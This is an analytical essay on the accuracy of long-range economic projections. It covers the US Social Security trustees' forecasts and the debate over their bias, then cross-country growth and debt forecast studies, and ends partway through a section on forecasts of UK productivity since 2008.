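- The 75-year balance (actuaries call it the actuarial balance) compares income and cost over the whole period, with distant years discounted at the rate of interest. It counts existing reserves as income and a final reserve of one year's spending as a cost.

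In the 2026 report, the 75-year balance is −4.42% of payroll, so immediately and permanently raising the tax rate by about 4.4 percentage points would close the gap. Reserves stood at 151% of a year's cost at the start of 2026. The trustees project that the reserves will run out in 2034, when income would cover 83% of scheduled benefits. These figures combine two legally separate funds, and the larger one, for retirement and survivors' benefits, would run out in 2032.

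| 2026 report | Low-cost | Intermediate | High-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reserves run out | 2048 | 2034 | 2032 |
| 75-year balance (% of payroll) | −0.64 | −4.42 | −9.42 |

The low-cost alternative shifts all the main assumptions in the programme's favour, with more births, a slower fall in death rates, faster wage growth and lower unemployment. The high-cost alternative does the reverse. The trustees call it "unlikely" that costs will fall outside the range between the two, but give no probability. Since 2003 they have also published random simulations. In the 2023 edition, reserves ran out between 2031 and 2040 in 95% of the 5,000 simulations.

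The alternatives assume that everything goes well or badly at once, so the range for total cost can be wide even when the range for a single input, such as life expectancy, is narrow. Repeated misses on life expectancy therefore don't prove that the financial ranges are also too narrow.

### What became of the 1983 projection

In 1977, Congress passed a law that was supposed to keep Social Security in balance for about 50 years. Three years later, the trustees warned that the retirement fund would be unable to pay full benefits by early 1982 (Huston 2023, *Social Security*, an analysis for the Congressional Research Service). By the time Congress passed another rescue in 1983, the programme was months or weeks from missing payments (Huston and Nuschler 2022, *Social Security*). To avoid a repeat, Congress used pessimistic assumptions for the near term and the trustees' best estimates for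 the long term. The 75-year balance rose from −1.82% of payroll to +0.02%, and the trustees projected that reserves would last the full 75 years.

By 1985 the trustees were projecting that the Social Security trust funds would be depleted in 2049. The table shows the projected depletion date in later reports. The dates for reports up to 2020 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2022).

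| Report | Combined reserves run out | 75-year balance (% of payroll) |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | not within 75 years | +0.02 |
| 1985 | 2049 | −0.41 |
| 1990 | 2043 | −0.91 |
| 1997 | 2029 | −2.23 |
| 2003 | 2042 | −1.92 |
| 2008 | 2041 | −1.70 |
| 2012 | 2033 | −2.67 |
| 2020 | 2035 | −3.21 |
| 2026 | 2034 | −4.42 |

In 1983, the trustees projected that Social Security's costs would exceed its non-interest income from 2021 and its total income from 2047, when reserves would start to shrink. Costs exceeded non-interest income in 2010 and total income in 2021, so reserves began to shrink 26 years early. Revisions to the projected depletion date have gone in both directions. If reserves run out in 2034, the 1997 projection will have been five years too early and the 2003 projection eight years too late.

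The programme's actuaries sort each year's change in the 75-year balance by cause. *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance* (Chu and Burkhalter, 2026) lists these changes for every report since 1983. The next table adds up the yearly figures separately for reports through 2000 and for later reports. Some rows don't add exactly because of rounding.

| Cause of change (% of payroll) | 1984–2000 reports | 2001–2026 reports | Total since 1983 |
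|---|---|---|---|
| Moving 75-year window | −0.94 | −1.55 | −2.51 |
| Economic data and assumptions | −0.32 | −0.57 | −0.90 |
| Demographic data and assumptions | +0.68 | −1.19 | −0.51 |
| Disability data and assumptions | −0.74 | +0.43 | −0.31 |
| Laws and regulations | +0.16 | −0.42 | −0.26 |
| Methods and programme data | −0.73 | +0.78 | +0.05 |
| Total | −1.91 | −2.53 | −4.44 |

More than half of the decline comes from the moving window. Each new report drops a year from the start of the period and adds one at the end, when the programme is running a large deficit. The balance would have fallen for this reason even if every projection had come true, so this part of the decline isn't a forecasting error. It also means that the 1983 law provided for balance over only one particular 75-year period.

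Excluding the effects of the moving 75-year window and new laws, changes in data, assumptions and methods lowered the balance by about 1.7% of payroll, almost as much as the 1.84 points that Congress added in 1983. The net figures also include large changes that offset each other. Changes in methods and programme data, for example, lowered the balance by 0.73 points by 2000 and have raised it by 0.78 since. In 1985, a change in how the actuaries estimated the ages of immigrants was the main reason the balance fell by 0.35 points, and in 2008 new methods and assumptions for immigration were the main reason it rose by 0.26.

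Since 2012 the projected depletion date has stayed between 2033 and 2035, while the 75-year balance has fallen from −2.67% to −4.42%. The balance can worsen without moving the depletion date because it also depends on much later years. In 2026 the trustees cut their long-run birth rate assumption from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman. That lowered the 75-year balance by 0.33 points but hardly affects the program's finances in 2034, since children born now won't pay payroll taxes for about two decades. Mainly because of this cut, the annual deficit projected for 2100 rose from 4.86% of payroll in the 2025 report to 6.57% in the 2026 report.

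### Errors at different horizons

Huston compared the intermediate projections in the reports since 1983 with what happened, without adjusting for later laws. The table shows average absolute errors, in percentage points of payroll for the two rates and of annual cost for the trust fund ratio.

| Years ahead | Income rate | Cost rate | Trust fund ratio | Cost-rate projections scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
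| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 3 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 27 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 64 | 31 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 106 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 102 | 9 |
| 25 | 0.22 | 1.71 | 119 | 6 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 179 | 2 |

The income rate is easy to project because the law sets the tax rate. Errors in the cost rate grow quickly over the first five years and then level off for a long stretch. Ten years ahead, they average about 7% of the cost rate, which is respectable. The dip in errors at fifteen years probably reflects which reports are old enough to count more than any advantage of a longer horizon. The rows for 25 and 30 years are based on very few projections.

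The trust fund ratio is much harder to project because each year's error accumulates in the reserves, as it does in federal debt. Fifteen years ahead, the average absolute error is 106 points, more than a full year of benefits. Most of the fourteen projections must have missed by a wide margin, because the root mean square error is only slightly higher, at about 116 points. Huston instead attributes the high average to some especially large errors, because the mean squared error is far above the average absolute error, but those two measures are in different units and can't be compared directly.

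These errors give a rough idea of how uncertain the 2034 depletion date is. Projections of the ratio eight years ahead have been off by 49 points on average. Reserves are now projected to fall from 151% of a year's cost to zero in about eight and a half years, or about 18 points a year, so an error of average size would move the date by nearly three years. Huston's analysis uses absolute errors, so it can't show whether the date would move earlier or later.

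### The 2015 audit

Kashin, King and Soneji (2015), in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, examined the direction of the forecast errors. They evaluated forecasts of the cost rate, annual balance and trust fund ratio in the 1978 to 2013 reports, at horizons of one to ten years, and forecasts of life expectancy in the 1982 to 2010 reports.

Until about 2000, the financial errors went in both directions with no clear pattern. After that they grew and tended to make the trust funds look healthier than they turned out to be, in projections one year ahead as well as ten. The largest errors in the cost rate were also the most likely to fall outside the range between the low-cost and high-cost alternatives. The ranges for the trust fund ratio contained the actual outcome somewhat more often.

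This clean record before 2000 covers only the first ten years of each projection. For the full 75 years, the actuaries' table shows that revisions, leaving out the moving window and new laws, took 1.11 points off the long-run balance in the 17 reports up to 2000 and 0.55 points in the 26 reports since. So the trustees were correcting their long-run projections downwards even while their short-run ones looked unbiased. Revisions aren't errors, since nobody yet knows the outcome, but a good record over the first ten years did not guarantee that the later years of a projection were reliable.

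The errors in life expectancy started earlier. In every report from 1982 to 2010, the trustees underestimated American men's life expectancy in 2010, as measured by that year's death rates. Only one of their 29 published ranges for men's life expectancy at 65 contained the actual figure. In the 2005 report, they projected that a 65-year-old man in 2010 would have 16.6 more years to live, and the actual figure was 17.9.

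Those 28 misses all concern one number, so they are far from independent. They are hard to excuse because even the ranges published only a few years before 2010 missed. Nearly every range published after 2000 for life expectancy, whether for men or women, at birth or at 65, also missed.

Kashin, King and Soneji, in *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts*, trace the problem to a change in trend that the actuaries' method was slow to reflect. Among men aged 85, death rates fell by 0.3% a year from 1991 to 2000 and by 2.6% a year from 2001 to 2010. The actuaries began with the trend of the previous 20 years, then moved gradually over the next 23 years to a long-run rate chosen by judgement. They had to choose 210 such rates, one for each combination of five age groups, two sexes, seven causes of death and three alternatives.

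A 20-year trend line responds slowly when the trend changes. Suppose death rates fall by 0.3% a year for fifteen years and then by 2.6% a year for five. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of those rates gives a decline of only about 0.7% a year. Even after ten years at the faster pace, it gives about 1.5%. The actuaries could have used their judgement to make up the difference, but they preferred to go slowly. In a reply to a 2013 newspaper article by King and Soneji, the Social Security Administration said its actuaries generally change their methods "in measured and incremental steps". As with CBO and Medicare, such caution means that after a real change of trend, several reports in a row will err in the same direction.

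Births showed a similar pattern. In their 2010 report, the trustees overestimated that year's births by about 315,000, or 8%. They could be that far off about the current year because final birth data arrive years late. Their projections of legal immigration were much more accurate, largely because Congress sets the level.

### Was it the recession?

Blahous, one of the two public trustees at the time, accepted the audit's factual findings in *The Social Security Trustees' Respectable Projection Record (Part 1)* but disputed what they meant. He argued that the financial projections were wrong because of the recession of 2007 to 2009, which no major forecaster had predicted. Trust fund ratios differed from the projections after 2008, mainly because payroll tax revenue fell short. Spending was very close to what the trustees had projected.

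Much of the apparent conflict between that last point and the audit comes from the choice of measure. The cost rate divides spending by taxable payroll. If the trustees project a cost rate of 12% and payroll turns out 5% smaller than projected, the cost rate will be 12.6% even if they got spending exactly right. Blahous also used current dollars, while Kashin and colleagues measured spending errors in 2010 dollars. Unexpectedly low inflation after 2008 held down benefits in current dollars and could have hidden an underestimate of their real cost.

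The recession is a poor explanation for the errors in life expectancy. Death rates tend to fall when unemployment rises, but Kashin and colleagues calculate that the recession would have lowered them by about 2.3%. The errors in the 2010 report correspond to 5.2% for men and 7.6% for women, and they had been growing since well before 2007. Mark Warshawsky, an economist who reviewed the dispute for the Mercatus Center, agreed with the audit that the recession couldn't account for the mortality errors and that the trustees consistently projected too many births.

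Blahous calls longevity "small potatoes", which is fair for the years the audit covered but wrong for the 75 years the trustees are meant to consider. Over ten years, the errors had very little effect on the programme's finances. The 1.3-year error in the 2005 report meant about 151,000 more retired men than expected. At a generous $15,000 each, they would have cost about $2.3 billion in 2010, when the whole programme cost $712.5 billion. The effect over 75 years was larger. According to the actuaries' table, demographic revisions between the 2008 and 2014 reports lowered the long-run balance by 0.48 points, almost as much as the 0.55 points from economic revisions.

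Blahous also objects to the charge that the trustees ignored their outside advisers. Three expert panels in a row told them to assume longer lives, but the same panels told them to assume faster wage growth, which would have made the finances look better. He argues that taking all of the advice would not have improved the projections. This is a good answer to the view that the trustees should have deferred to the panels, but it doesn't explain why they stuck to their own view on mortality after years of misses.

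He had also argued, in a 2013 article for the Manhattan Institute, that the trustees' reports already allow for much wider variation in the finances than King and Soneji had discussed. The point has some merit, because the trustees' high-cost alternative assumes that many things go wrong at once. But the audit showed that cost rates also fell outside the range.

The sample is also too short to show whether the financial bias was lasting. Only a handful of ten-year projections made after 2000 had reached their final year when the audit came out, and all of them ended in the slow recovery from the recession, so they amount to roughly one test. The recession probably caused most of the financial errors after 2000, and the actuaries' slow-moving methods probably caused the demographic ones.

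### Deaths and births after 2010

The Social Security Trustees continued to underestimate how long people live for a few years, but the error then reversed, which suggests it was not a fixed habit. In their 2013 report, they had to account for death rates substantially lower than they had projected. By the 2019 report, death rates were higher than expected, which helped raise the 75-year balance. In 2026 new data led the trustees to project higher death rates in all future years, which added another 0.09 points to the balance, even though they left out the worst pandemic years of 2020 to 2023. A forecaster who had responded to the audit by extending the rapid improvement of the 2000s would probably now be overestimating the programme's costs.

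The audit has held up well on births, where the errors continued in the same direction. The trustees lowered their long-run birth-rate assumption in 2020 and 2024, postponed the date for reaching it by ten years in 2025, and lowered it again in 2026.

In 2014 the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College predicted that, barring another financial crisis, the long-run deficit would grow only by the 0.06 points a year that the moving window adds. Over the next twelve reports that would have taken the balance from −2.88% to about −3.6%, but it reached −4.42%. Economic revisions over those years nearly cancelled out, despite the pandemic. Demographic revisions lowered the balance by 0.76 points, more than half of it in 2026, and new laws lowered it by 0.40, while lower disability costs raised it by 0.38.

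CBO's own projections for Social Security offer another check. Blahous showed that before the recession CBO had been further off than the trustees. By 2015, Warshawsky noted, CBO was much more pessimistic than they were, projecting that reserves would run out in 2029 and that the 75-year shortfall would be 4.4% of payroll, compared with the trustees' 2034 and 2.68%. Eleven years later, the trustees' shortfall estimate has risen to CBO's 2015 figure, though partly because the 75-year window has moved and new laws have passed. CBO's depletion date looks about five years too early, so the trustees were closer on the next two decades.

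### Policy effects smaller than the projection error

The actuaries also estimate, or "score", how proposed laws would change Social Security's finances. They had scored 93 proposals since 2000, which gave Kashin and colleagues 110 estimates to compare with the errors in the projections. The predicted effect was smaller than the average projection error since 2000 in 42% of these estimates, and smaller than the largest error in 95%. The actuaries calculated, for example, that President Obama's executive actions on immigration would change the cost rate by an average of 0.04% of payroll over 75 years. In their companion paper, Kashin and colleagues concluded that fewer than 10% of the scores for major proposals differed statistically from random noise.

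Even a small policy effect can be estimated with some confidence because, as Aaron noted, errors common to the projections with and without the policy largely cancel. Ignoring any change in how much people work, raising the payroll tax rate by one percentage point brings in about 1% of taxable payroll however long they live. The savings from a higher retirement age are less certain, because they depend on how many people reach that age and how long they live afterwards.

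The economist Peter Diamond made a similar objection, using the example of a policy that pays out $1 million today. Nobody would doubt its cost just because the programme's finances in 75 years are uncertain. Kashin, King and Soneji (2016), in *Scoring Social Security Proposals*, replied with a formula. Let *B* be the projection under current law and *C* the projection with the proposal in force. Then:

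variance of (*C* − *B*) = [1 + *a*(*a* − 2*r*)] × variance of *B*

Here *a* is the standard deviation of *C* divided by that of *B*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The score is at least as uncertain as the baseline whenever *a* is at least twice *r*. If a proposal adds little uncertainty and the errors are highly correlated, say *a* = 1.1 and *r* = 0.95, the typical error in the score is about a third of the typical error in the baseline. With *a* = 2 and *r* = 0.5, it is 1.7 times the baseline error.

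So the answer depends on *a* and *r*. Kashin and colleagues estimate them at 3.5 and 0.51, which would settle the matter in their favour. But they take these numbers from the range of proposals that the actuaries have scored since 2000, and that range doesn't measure uncertainty about any one proposal. Some of the proposals would close most of the funding gap and others would barely reduce it, so *C* would vary a lot between proposals even if the actuaries knew the effect of each one exactly.

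They are more convincing when they say that Diamond's example is unusually simple. The typical proposal has five major provisions and 28 interactions between them, and many of the effects have no precedent. The error for such packages could well be large, but nobody can say how large, because the actuaries publish no ranges for their scores and have not released enough of their methods for outsiders to reproduce the scores.

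## Cross-country studies of growth and debt forecasts

Studies that pool many countries offer more independent tests than audits of a single country's projections. They still offer fewer independent tests than there are countries, because a worldwide shock such as the 2008 financial crisis hits most countries at once. Most of these studies also examine forecasts only up to five years ahead. Their main advantage is that they cover forecasters with different employers, methods and motives, which helps explain why the errors tend to be in one direction.

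### How weakly one decade's growth predicts the next

Long-range forecasts often start from a country's recent growth, so their accuracy depends partly on how long fast or slow growth lasts. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) compared growth in GDP per person across decades from the 1950s to the 2000s, for between 66 and 142 countries. The correlation between growth in one decade and growth in the next ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. When the two decades were separated by another decade, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.28. A correlation close to 1 would mean that fast growers stayed fast and slow growers stayed slow, while one close to 0 would mean that past growth was no guide to later growth.

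Countries with exceptional growth in one decade therefore tend to be much closer to average in the next, a pattern called regression to the mean. Suppose a country grew by 8% a year over the past decade, the world average is 2% and the correlation is 0.3. If growth rates vary equally widely in both decades, the best guess for the next decade is:

expected growth = world average + correlation × (past growth − world average) = 2 + 0.3 × (8 − 2) = 3.8% a year

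The lowest and highest correlations in the data give forecasts of 3.4% and 4.2% a year. Income per person would rise by 116% over the decade at 8% a year, but by 45% at 3.8%. Growth tends to slow after an exceptional decade because such a decade usually combines lasting strengths with temporary good luck, and only the strengths carry over. For a country that shrank by 1% a year, the same formula predicts growth of about 1.1%.

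The guess is also very uncertain. Growth rates have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across countries, and a correlation of 0.3 barely reduces that uncertainty. Roughly two-thirds of countries like the one in the example would grow by between 1.9% and 5.7% a year. Continued growth of 8% would have about a one-in-seventy chance if the errors followed a bell curve, but in developing countries they probably don't, because growth there often changes suddenly and by a lot.

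Pritchett and Summers applied this reasoning to China and India, where GDP per person had grown by 9.7% and 6.0% a year from 2000 to 2010. Their formula, which also allowed for poorer countries catching up, predicted annual growth of 5.0% in China and 4.2% in India from 2013 to 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had forecast 6.6% for China and 6.7% for India from 2011 to 2030. According to their national accounts, income per person grew by between 5% and 6% a year in China and by about 5% in India from 2013 to 2023, a decade that included the pandemic. Both countries grew somewhat faster than the formula predicted, but so far they have grown more slowly than the OECD forecast.

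Pritchett and Summers found that growth was less persistent in larger countries when they left out China and India and let persistence vary with size. They ran this test to address the objection that China and India are too large to behave like typical countries. Two other large countries, Brazil after 1980 and Japan after 1991, went from rapid growth to long stagnation. Pritchett and Summers also estimated persistence separately for countries with above-average and below-average growth, and it was 0.44 for the fast growers and 0.07 for the slow ones. Using 0.44 raises the forecast in the worked example from 3.8% to 4.6%, still far below 8%.

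Simple extrapolation works well for countries that already grow at about the average rate. Extending Denmark's growth rate from before the First World War, 1.9% a year, would have predicted its income per person in 2010 to within about 1%. Assuming regression to the mean would have given almost the same answer. That assumption is therefore little help in judging projections for the United States or other rich countries with growth near 2%, and it cannot be used to predict a change in the world average.

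### Growth forecasts by the IMF and the World Bank

Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, tested whether official forecasters allow enough for regression to the mean. They collected 308 twenty-year growth projections that IMF and World Bank staff had made from 2006 onwards in regular assessments of whether 70 low-income countries could carry their debts. Because these were too recent to score, they compared the projections with a formula estimated from growth in 142 countries between 1950 and 2010.

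For a country whose income per person had grown at the sample's average rate of 2.4% a year, the typical staff projection for the next ten years was 3.1% a year, 1.1 percentage points higher than the formula's 2.0%. The gap was wider over twenty years. The gap is not a measured forecast error. Growth in low-income countries had averaged 0.7% in the 1980s and 3.1% in the 2000s, so whether 3.1% was too high depended heavily on which decade future growth would resemble.

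Ho and Mauro measured actual errors in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* forecasts for 188 countries, up to five years ahead. With forecasts from 2008 onwards left out, the average error was close to zero for the current year and rose to an overestimate of about 0.3 percentage points three to five years ahead. The formula's median errors were less than 0.1 points at every horizon, but Ho and Mauro had estimated it partly from the same years, so it looks more accurate than it would have been in real time.

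An average error of 0.3 percentage points is small next to the variation between countries, but a lasting error of one point would matter a great deal. *Prognosis* (Ho and Mauro, 2015) gives the example of a country that expects its debt to stay at 50% of GDP. If growth is one percentage point a year lower than expected, and each 1% of lost GDP adds 0.3% of GDP to the deficit, debt exceeds 70% of GDP after ten years and 120% after twenty.

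Ten-year forecasts have a similar record, at least for 2008 to 2018. In an article on technology and long-term growth, the IMF (2019) compared actual world growth in each of those years with the forecast made a decade earlier. The forecast was too high in every year except 2010. Because the period includes the financial crisis and a slow recovery, the eleven comparisons are close to a single test, much like CBO's run of sixteen overestimates of spending.

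### Governments' forecasts of their own budgets

Governments have more at stake in their own forecasts than the IMF does. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, Frankel (2011) collected official forecasts of growth and budget balances from 33 countries, 26 of them European. The table shows the average errors he found alongside those Ho and Mauro found for the IMF. Positive numbers mean the forecast was too optimistic.

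| Years ahead | IMF: growth (points) | Governments: growth (points) | Governments: budget balance (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| 3 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +1.5 |

The governments' forecasts look much more optimistic than the IMF's, but the two samples cover different countries and years. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up to Frankel's study, reports that most of his data fall between 1999 and 2011. The financial crisis therefore has a large effect on his averages, especially for forecasts made three years ahead, of which he had only 175.

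Much of the budget error came from overestimating growth. For each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast, the budget balance fell short by about 0.5% of GDP. The growth error of 1.8 points therefore explains roughly 0.9 percentage points of the 1.5% of GDP by which three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic. British and American three-year forecasts were worse than average, too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. That was roughly the size of the two countries' average deficits, so their governments had in effect kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear.

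Frankel also found more optimism during booms and among countries subject to the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, which limits budget deficits to 3% of GDP. Every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro-area governments that exceeded the limit forecast that their deficits would soon be below it. A government that must promise to meet a target can meet it on paper by raising its growth forecast, without cutting spending or raising taxes.

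Chile had no such optimistic bias, and Frankel credits the budget institutions it created in 2000 to protect forecasts from political pressure. He may be right, but the evidence is thin. The other countries whose budget forecasts were too pessimistic on average were Canada, New Zealand and South Africa, which all export commodities, as Chile does. Ho and Mauro found that IMF growth forecasts for fuel exporters were too low over a similar period, so unexpectedly high export earnings may explain part of Chile's record.

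The findings for Britain depend heavily on the years studied. Earlier research that Frankel reviews found that British governments tended to overestimate their deficits, and treated Britain as an exception to the optimistic forecasts elsewhere in Europe. In Frankel's later data, Britain is among the most optimistic countries in the sample.

### Forecasts of public debt

*Worse than you think* (Estefania-Flores, Furceri and colleagues, 2023) compares actual debt in 174 countries with forecasts from the IMF (1995 to 2020) and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a private forecaster (2007 to 2020). Actual debt was higher than the five-year-ahead forecasts by about 10% of GDP on average. CBO's average error over a similar horizon is close to zero, but CBO removes the effect of laws passed after the forecast, and *Worse than you think* does not.

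Optimism about growth or budget balances explained only part of the gap. Debt can also rise because a government rescues banks or takes over the debts of state companies, or because its currency falls and its foreign debts become more expensive. A forecast of the annual deficit may miss all of these.

Recent evidence on poorer countries suggests that the problem has continued. The Finance for Development Lab's *Decomposing forecast errors in LIC-DSAs, 2013-2024* covers 605 debt assessments of low-income countries, the same kind of document that Ho and Mauro used. On average, the assessments underestimated debt over the following five years. According to The Unassuming Economist's summary of the findings, *How Do Debt Forecasts Get Wrong?*, the main cause was deficits larger than projected, which occurred because governments collected less revenue than expected, and the second was overestimated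 growth.

In 2017 the IMF and World Bank reformed these assessments and added checks on whether the forecasts were realistic. The bias shrank slightly afterwards, but not by a statistically significant amount. Staff only began using the new checks in 2018 and the pandemic arrived two years later, so this is not yet a fair test of the reform.

### Why the forecasts lean towards optimism

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the optimism, and some of them make different predictions that the data can check.

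Compared with Ho and Mauro's formula, the typical ten-year staff projection was 0.9 percentage points too high for a country that had not grown at all, 1.1 points for an average country and 1.4 points for one that had grown by 8% a year. Simply extrapolating recent growth would make forecasts too high for countries that had grown fast and too low for those that had grown slowly. Extrapolation can therefore explain why the gap widens for the fastest-growing countries, but not why projections were also too high for other countries. Ho and Mauro caution against separating the effects of extrapolation and general optimism too precisely.

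Pritchett and Summers give more weight to extrapolation of past growth as a source of forecast error. In the IMF's 2013 forecasts for 185 countries, countries whose past growth was one percentage point higher were forecast to grow 0.48 points faster on average. In historical outcomes over similar periods, the corresponding difference was 0.26 points. Both estimates are imprecise, and the gap between them is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

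Rare disasters are a more innocent explanation for the optimism. Suppose an economy grows by 3% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 5% in the tenth, so that average growth is 2.2%. A forecaster who always predicts 3% will be right 90% of the time but 0.8 percentage points too optimistic on average. Ho and Mauro point out that forecasters rarely build in a civil war or a financial crisis, because nobody knows when the next one will come.

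In the IMF's five-year forecasts, the median error was about as large as the average, so the typical forecast was too optimistic even without a disaster. If disasters alone explained the optimism, the average error would still be positive, but the median would be close to zero because most forecasts would be about right. Estefania-Flores and colleagues found that debt in advanced economies exceeded the forecasts when an unexpected recession occurred within the forecast period, whereas debt in developing countries exceeded them with or without a recession. Unforeseen recessions may therefore explain most of the error in rich countries, but the error in poorer countries needs another explanation.

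The IMF's role as a lender may add to the optimism of its growth and deficit forecasts, but it cannot be the main cause, since forecasts for countries without loan programmes are also too optimistic. An IMF programme normally requires a forecast in which the borrower recovers, and Ho and Mauro found that growth forecasts were about half a percentage point more optimistic when a country was about to enter a programme. Part of that gap may have other causes, because such countries are usually in trouble already and some later abandoned the policies that the forecast assumed. Estefania-Flores and colleagues found no significant difference in debt forecast errors between countries with and without programmes. In the low-income assessments, programme countries had more accurate debt forecasts but less accurate deficit forecasts.

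The evidence for political incentives is stronger, especially from euro-area governments that kept forecasting deficits just within the legal limit. Debt errors are also larger around elections. Yet forecasters with no budget to defend can be optimistic too. Ho and Mauro found a similar gap between their formula and ten-year forecasts by the OECD, which uses one model for all countries, and by Consensus Forecasts, which averages private forecasts. Private forecasters may copy official ones, but the simpler explanation is that politics adds to an optimism that most forecasters share.

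Some of that shared optimism may be bad luck, because an unforeseen worldwide slowdown makes every forecaster look biased for a decade. The direction of US errors has changed with the economy. In research that Frankel cites, the White House budget office overestimated revenue from 1986 to 1993 and underestimated it from 1993 to 1999. Easterly (2013), in *The Role of Growth Slowdowns and Forecast Errors in Public Debt Crises*, reviews work that found optimistic forecasts under Presidents Reagan and Bush and pessimistic ones under Kennedy, Johnson and Clinton. Different administrations may have had different motives, but those with pessimistic forecasts also governed during periods of strong growth. There have been too few worldwide slowdowns since 1990 for the cross-country data to distinguish persistent optimism from a run of bad surprises.

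### Ranges for long-run growth drawn from history

If forecasters cannot remove these errors, they can at least publish ranges wide enough to include them. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, estimated such ranges from GDP per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. Their model treats each country's income as a worldwide trend plus the country's gap from that trend. The gap closes very slowly, typically taking more than 300 years to halve for OECD countries.

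Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, combined a survey of economists with a statistical method based on long-run trends. They estimated median world growth per person from 2010 to 2100 at 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The next table converts growth rates into income levels. Its range for Christensen and colleagues is one standard deviation either side of the median, which would contain about two-thirds of outcomes if they followed a bell curve.

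| Study and area | Period | Two-thirds range for annual growth per person (%) | Income at the end, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, US | 50 years from 2017 | 0.6 to 2.7 | 1.3 to 3.8 |
| Müller and colleagues, US | 100 years from 2017 | 0.7 to 2.6 | 2.0 to 13 |
| Müller and colleagues, world | 100 years from 2017 | 1.1 to 3.0 | 3.0 to 19 |
| Christensen and colleagues, world | 2010 to 2100 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 2.4 to 17 |

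The range for average US growth is slightly narrower over 100 years than over 50, but the range for the level of income is far wider. The two world ranges are very similar but not independent, because Christensen and colleagues used statistical methods that Müller and Watson had developed. Nordhaus concluded that the uncertainties "are much greater than people realize", according to the university summary *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018).

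Official ranges are usually narrower. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022) compares the Social Security trustees' assumptions for 2021 to 2045 with 68% ranges from an early version of Lunsford and West's study.

| Annual average, 2021–2045 (%) | Trustees' central figure | Trustees' low-cost to high-cost range | Statistical central figure | Statistical 68% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
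| GDP growth | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Consumer price inflation | 2.4 | 1.8 to 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 to 5.1 |
| Long-term interest rate | 4.1 | 3.3 to 5.1 | 1.0 | −1.7 to 3.7 |

The NBER summary describes the trustees' growth and productivity figures as basically in agreement with the statistical models. That is true of the central figures, but the trustees' range for GDP growth is only a little over half as wide as the statistical range, and growth should fall outside even the statistical range about a third of the time. The trustees' range for inflation is less than a quarter as wide as the statistical one, though the trustees attach no probability to their ranges.

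The statistical models also have weaknesses, including in their interest rate forecasts. A central forecast of 1.0% is close to US long-term rates in 2020, but rates have since risen well above it. The trustees' judgement that rates would return to about 4% has been more accurate so far, although CBO was wrong when it made the same kind of judgement throughout the 2010s.

Tests support using these models for forecasts up to about 25 years ahead. In the later version of their study, Lunsford and West tested six simple models on 136 economic series. For growth and other series that fluctuate around a stable average, one of the better models had a coverage rate (the share of outcomes that fell within its forecast ranges) close to the intended 68%. Half of its coverage rates were between 61% and 80% at ten years and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. None of the six models was reliable at fifty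 years.

Müller and colleagues tested their model by predicting growth over the next 20 to 40 years as if they were forecasting in 1977, 1987 and 1997. The predicted ranges did reasonably well from 1987 and 1997. From 1977 they were too optimistic about how countries would do relative to the worldwide trend, and about half of the outcomes fell in the lowest quarter of the predicted distribution. This was the same kind of error that official forecasters had made, although the model was not subject to political pressure or the need to justify loans.

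Pooling data across countries also keeps the model from producing absurd results. When Müller and colleagues used each country's own history alone, the median forecast was that South Korea would be more than six times as rich as the United States in a hundred years. But even with 118 years of data, they could not estimate how much the worldwide growth trend drifts, so they had to assume an amount. If they assume more drift, the model gives more weight to the slowdown in rich countries over the last 25 years of the data. The median forecast then falls and the range widens.

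## UK productivity since 2008 and why forecasts kept predicting a recovery

The formulas in the cross-country studies mostly forecast that a country's growth will move back towards an average, but in Britain after 2008 the average itself fell. Output per hour grew by 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, but by only 0.6% a year from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025). The OBR has published five-year forecasts about twice a year since 2010, and it repeatedly forecast a recovery that did not come.

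David Miles, one of the economists responsible for the OBR's forecasts, said that 15 years earlier people had expected GDP to be 30% higher than it is now (City AM, *UK economy nearly a third smaller thanks to 'catastrophically bad' productivity slowdown*). Slower productivity growth can account for most of a gap that large, because output per hour is 25% higher after 15 years of growth at 2.1% than after 15 years at 0.6%.

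Productivity growth slowed in other rich countries too, but Britain had the largest slowdown in the G7 group of large advanced economies. Finance and manufacturing accounted for three-quarters of Britain's slowdown, according to Bank of England research that the OBR cites. The OBR also points to trade, which grew rapidly as a share of GDP before the mid-2000s and then stagnated.

### Fifteen years of forecasts

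In June 2010 the OBR forecast that the economy would grow by 2.8% in 2012. It grew by 0.7%, according to the data available when ConservativeHome (2015) made the comparison. One year of GDP growth is weak evidence about productivity, but Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) found a similar error in the OBR's productivity forecasts. Their paper, *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, plots those forecasts against outcomes and shows that they were persistently too high, as if the OBR expected the pre-crisis trend to return.

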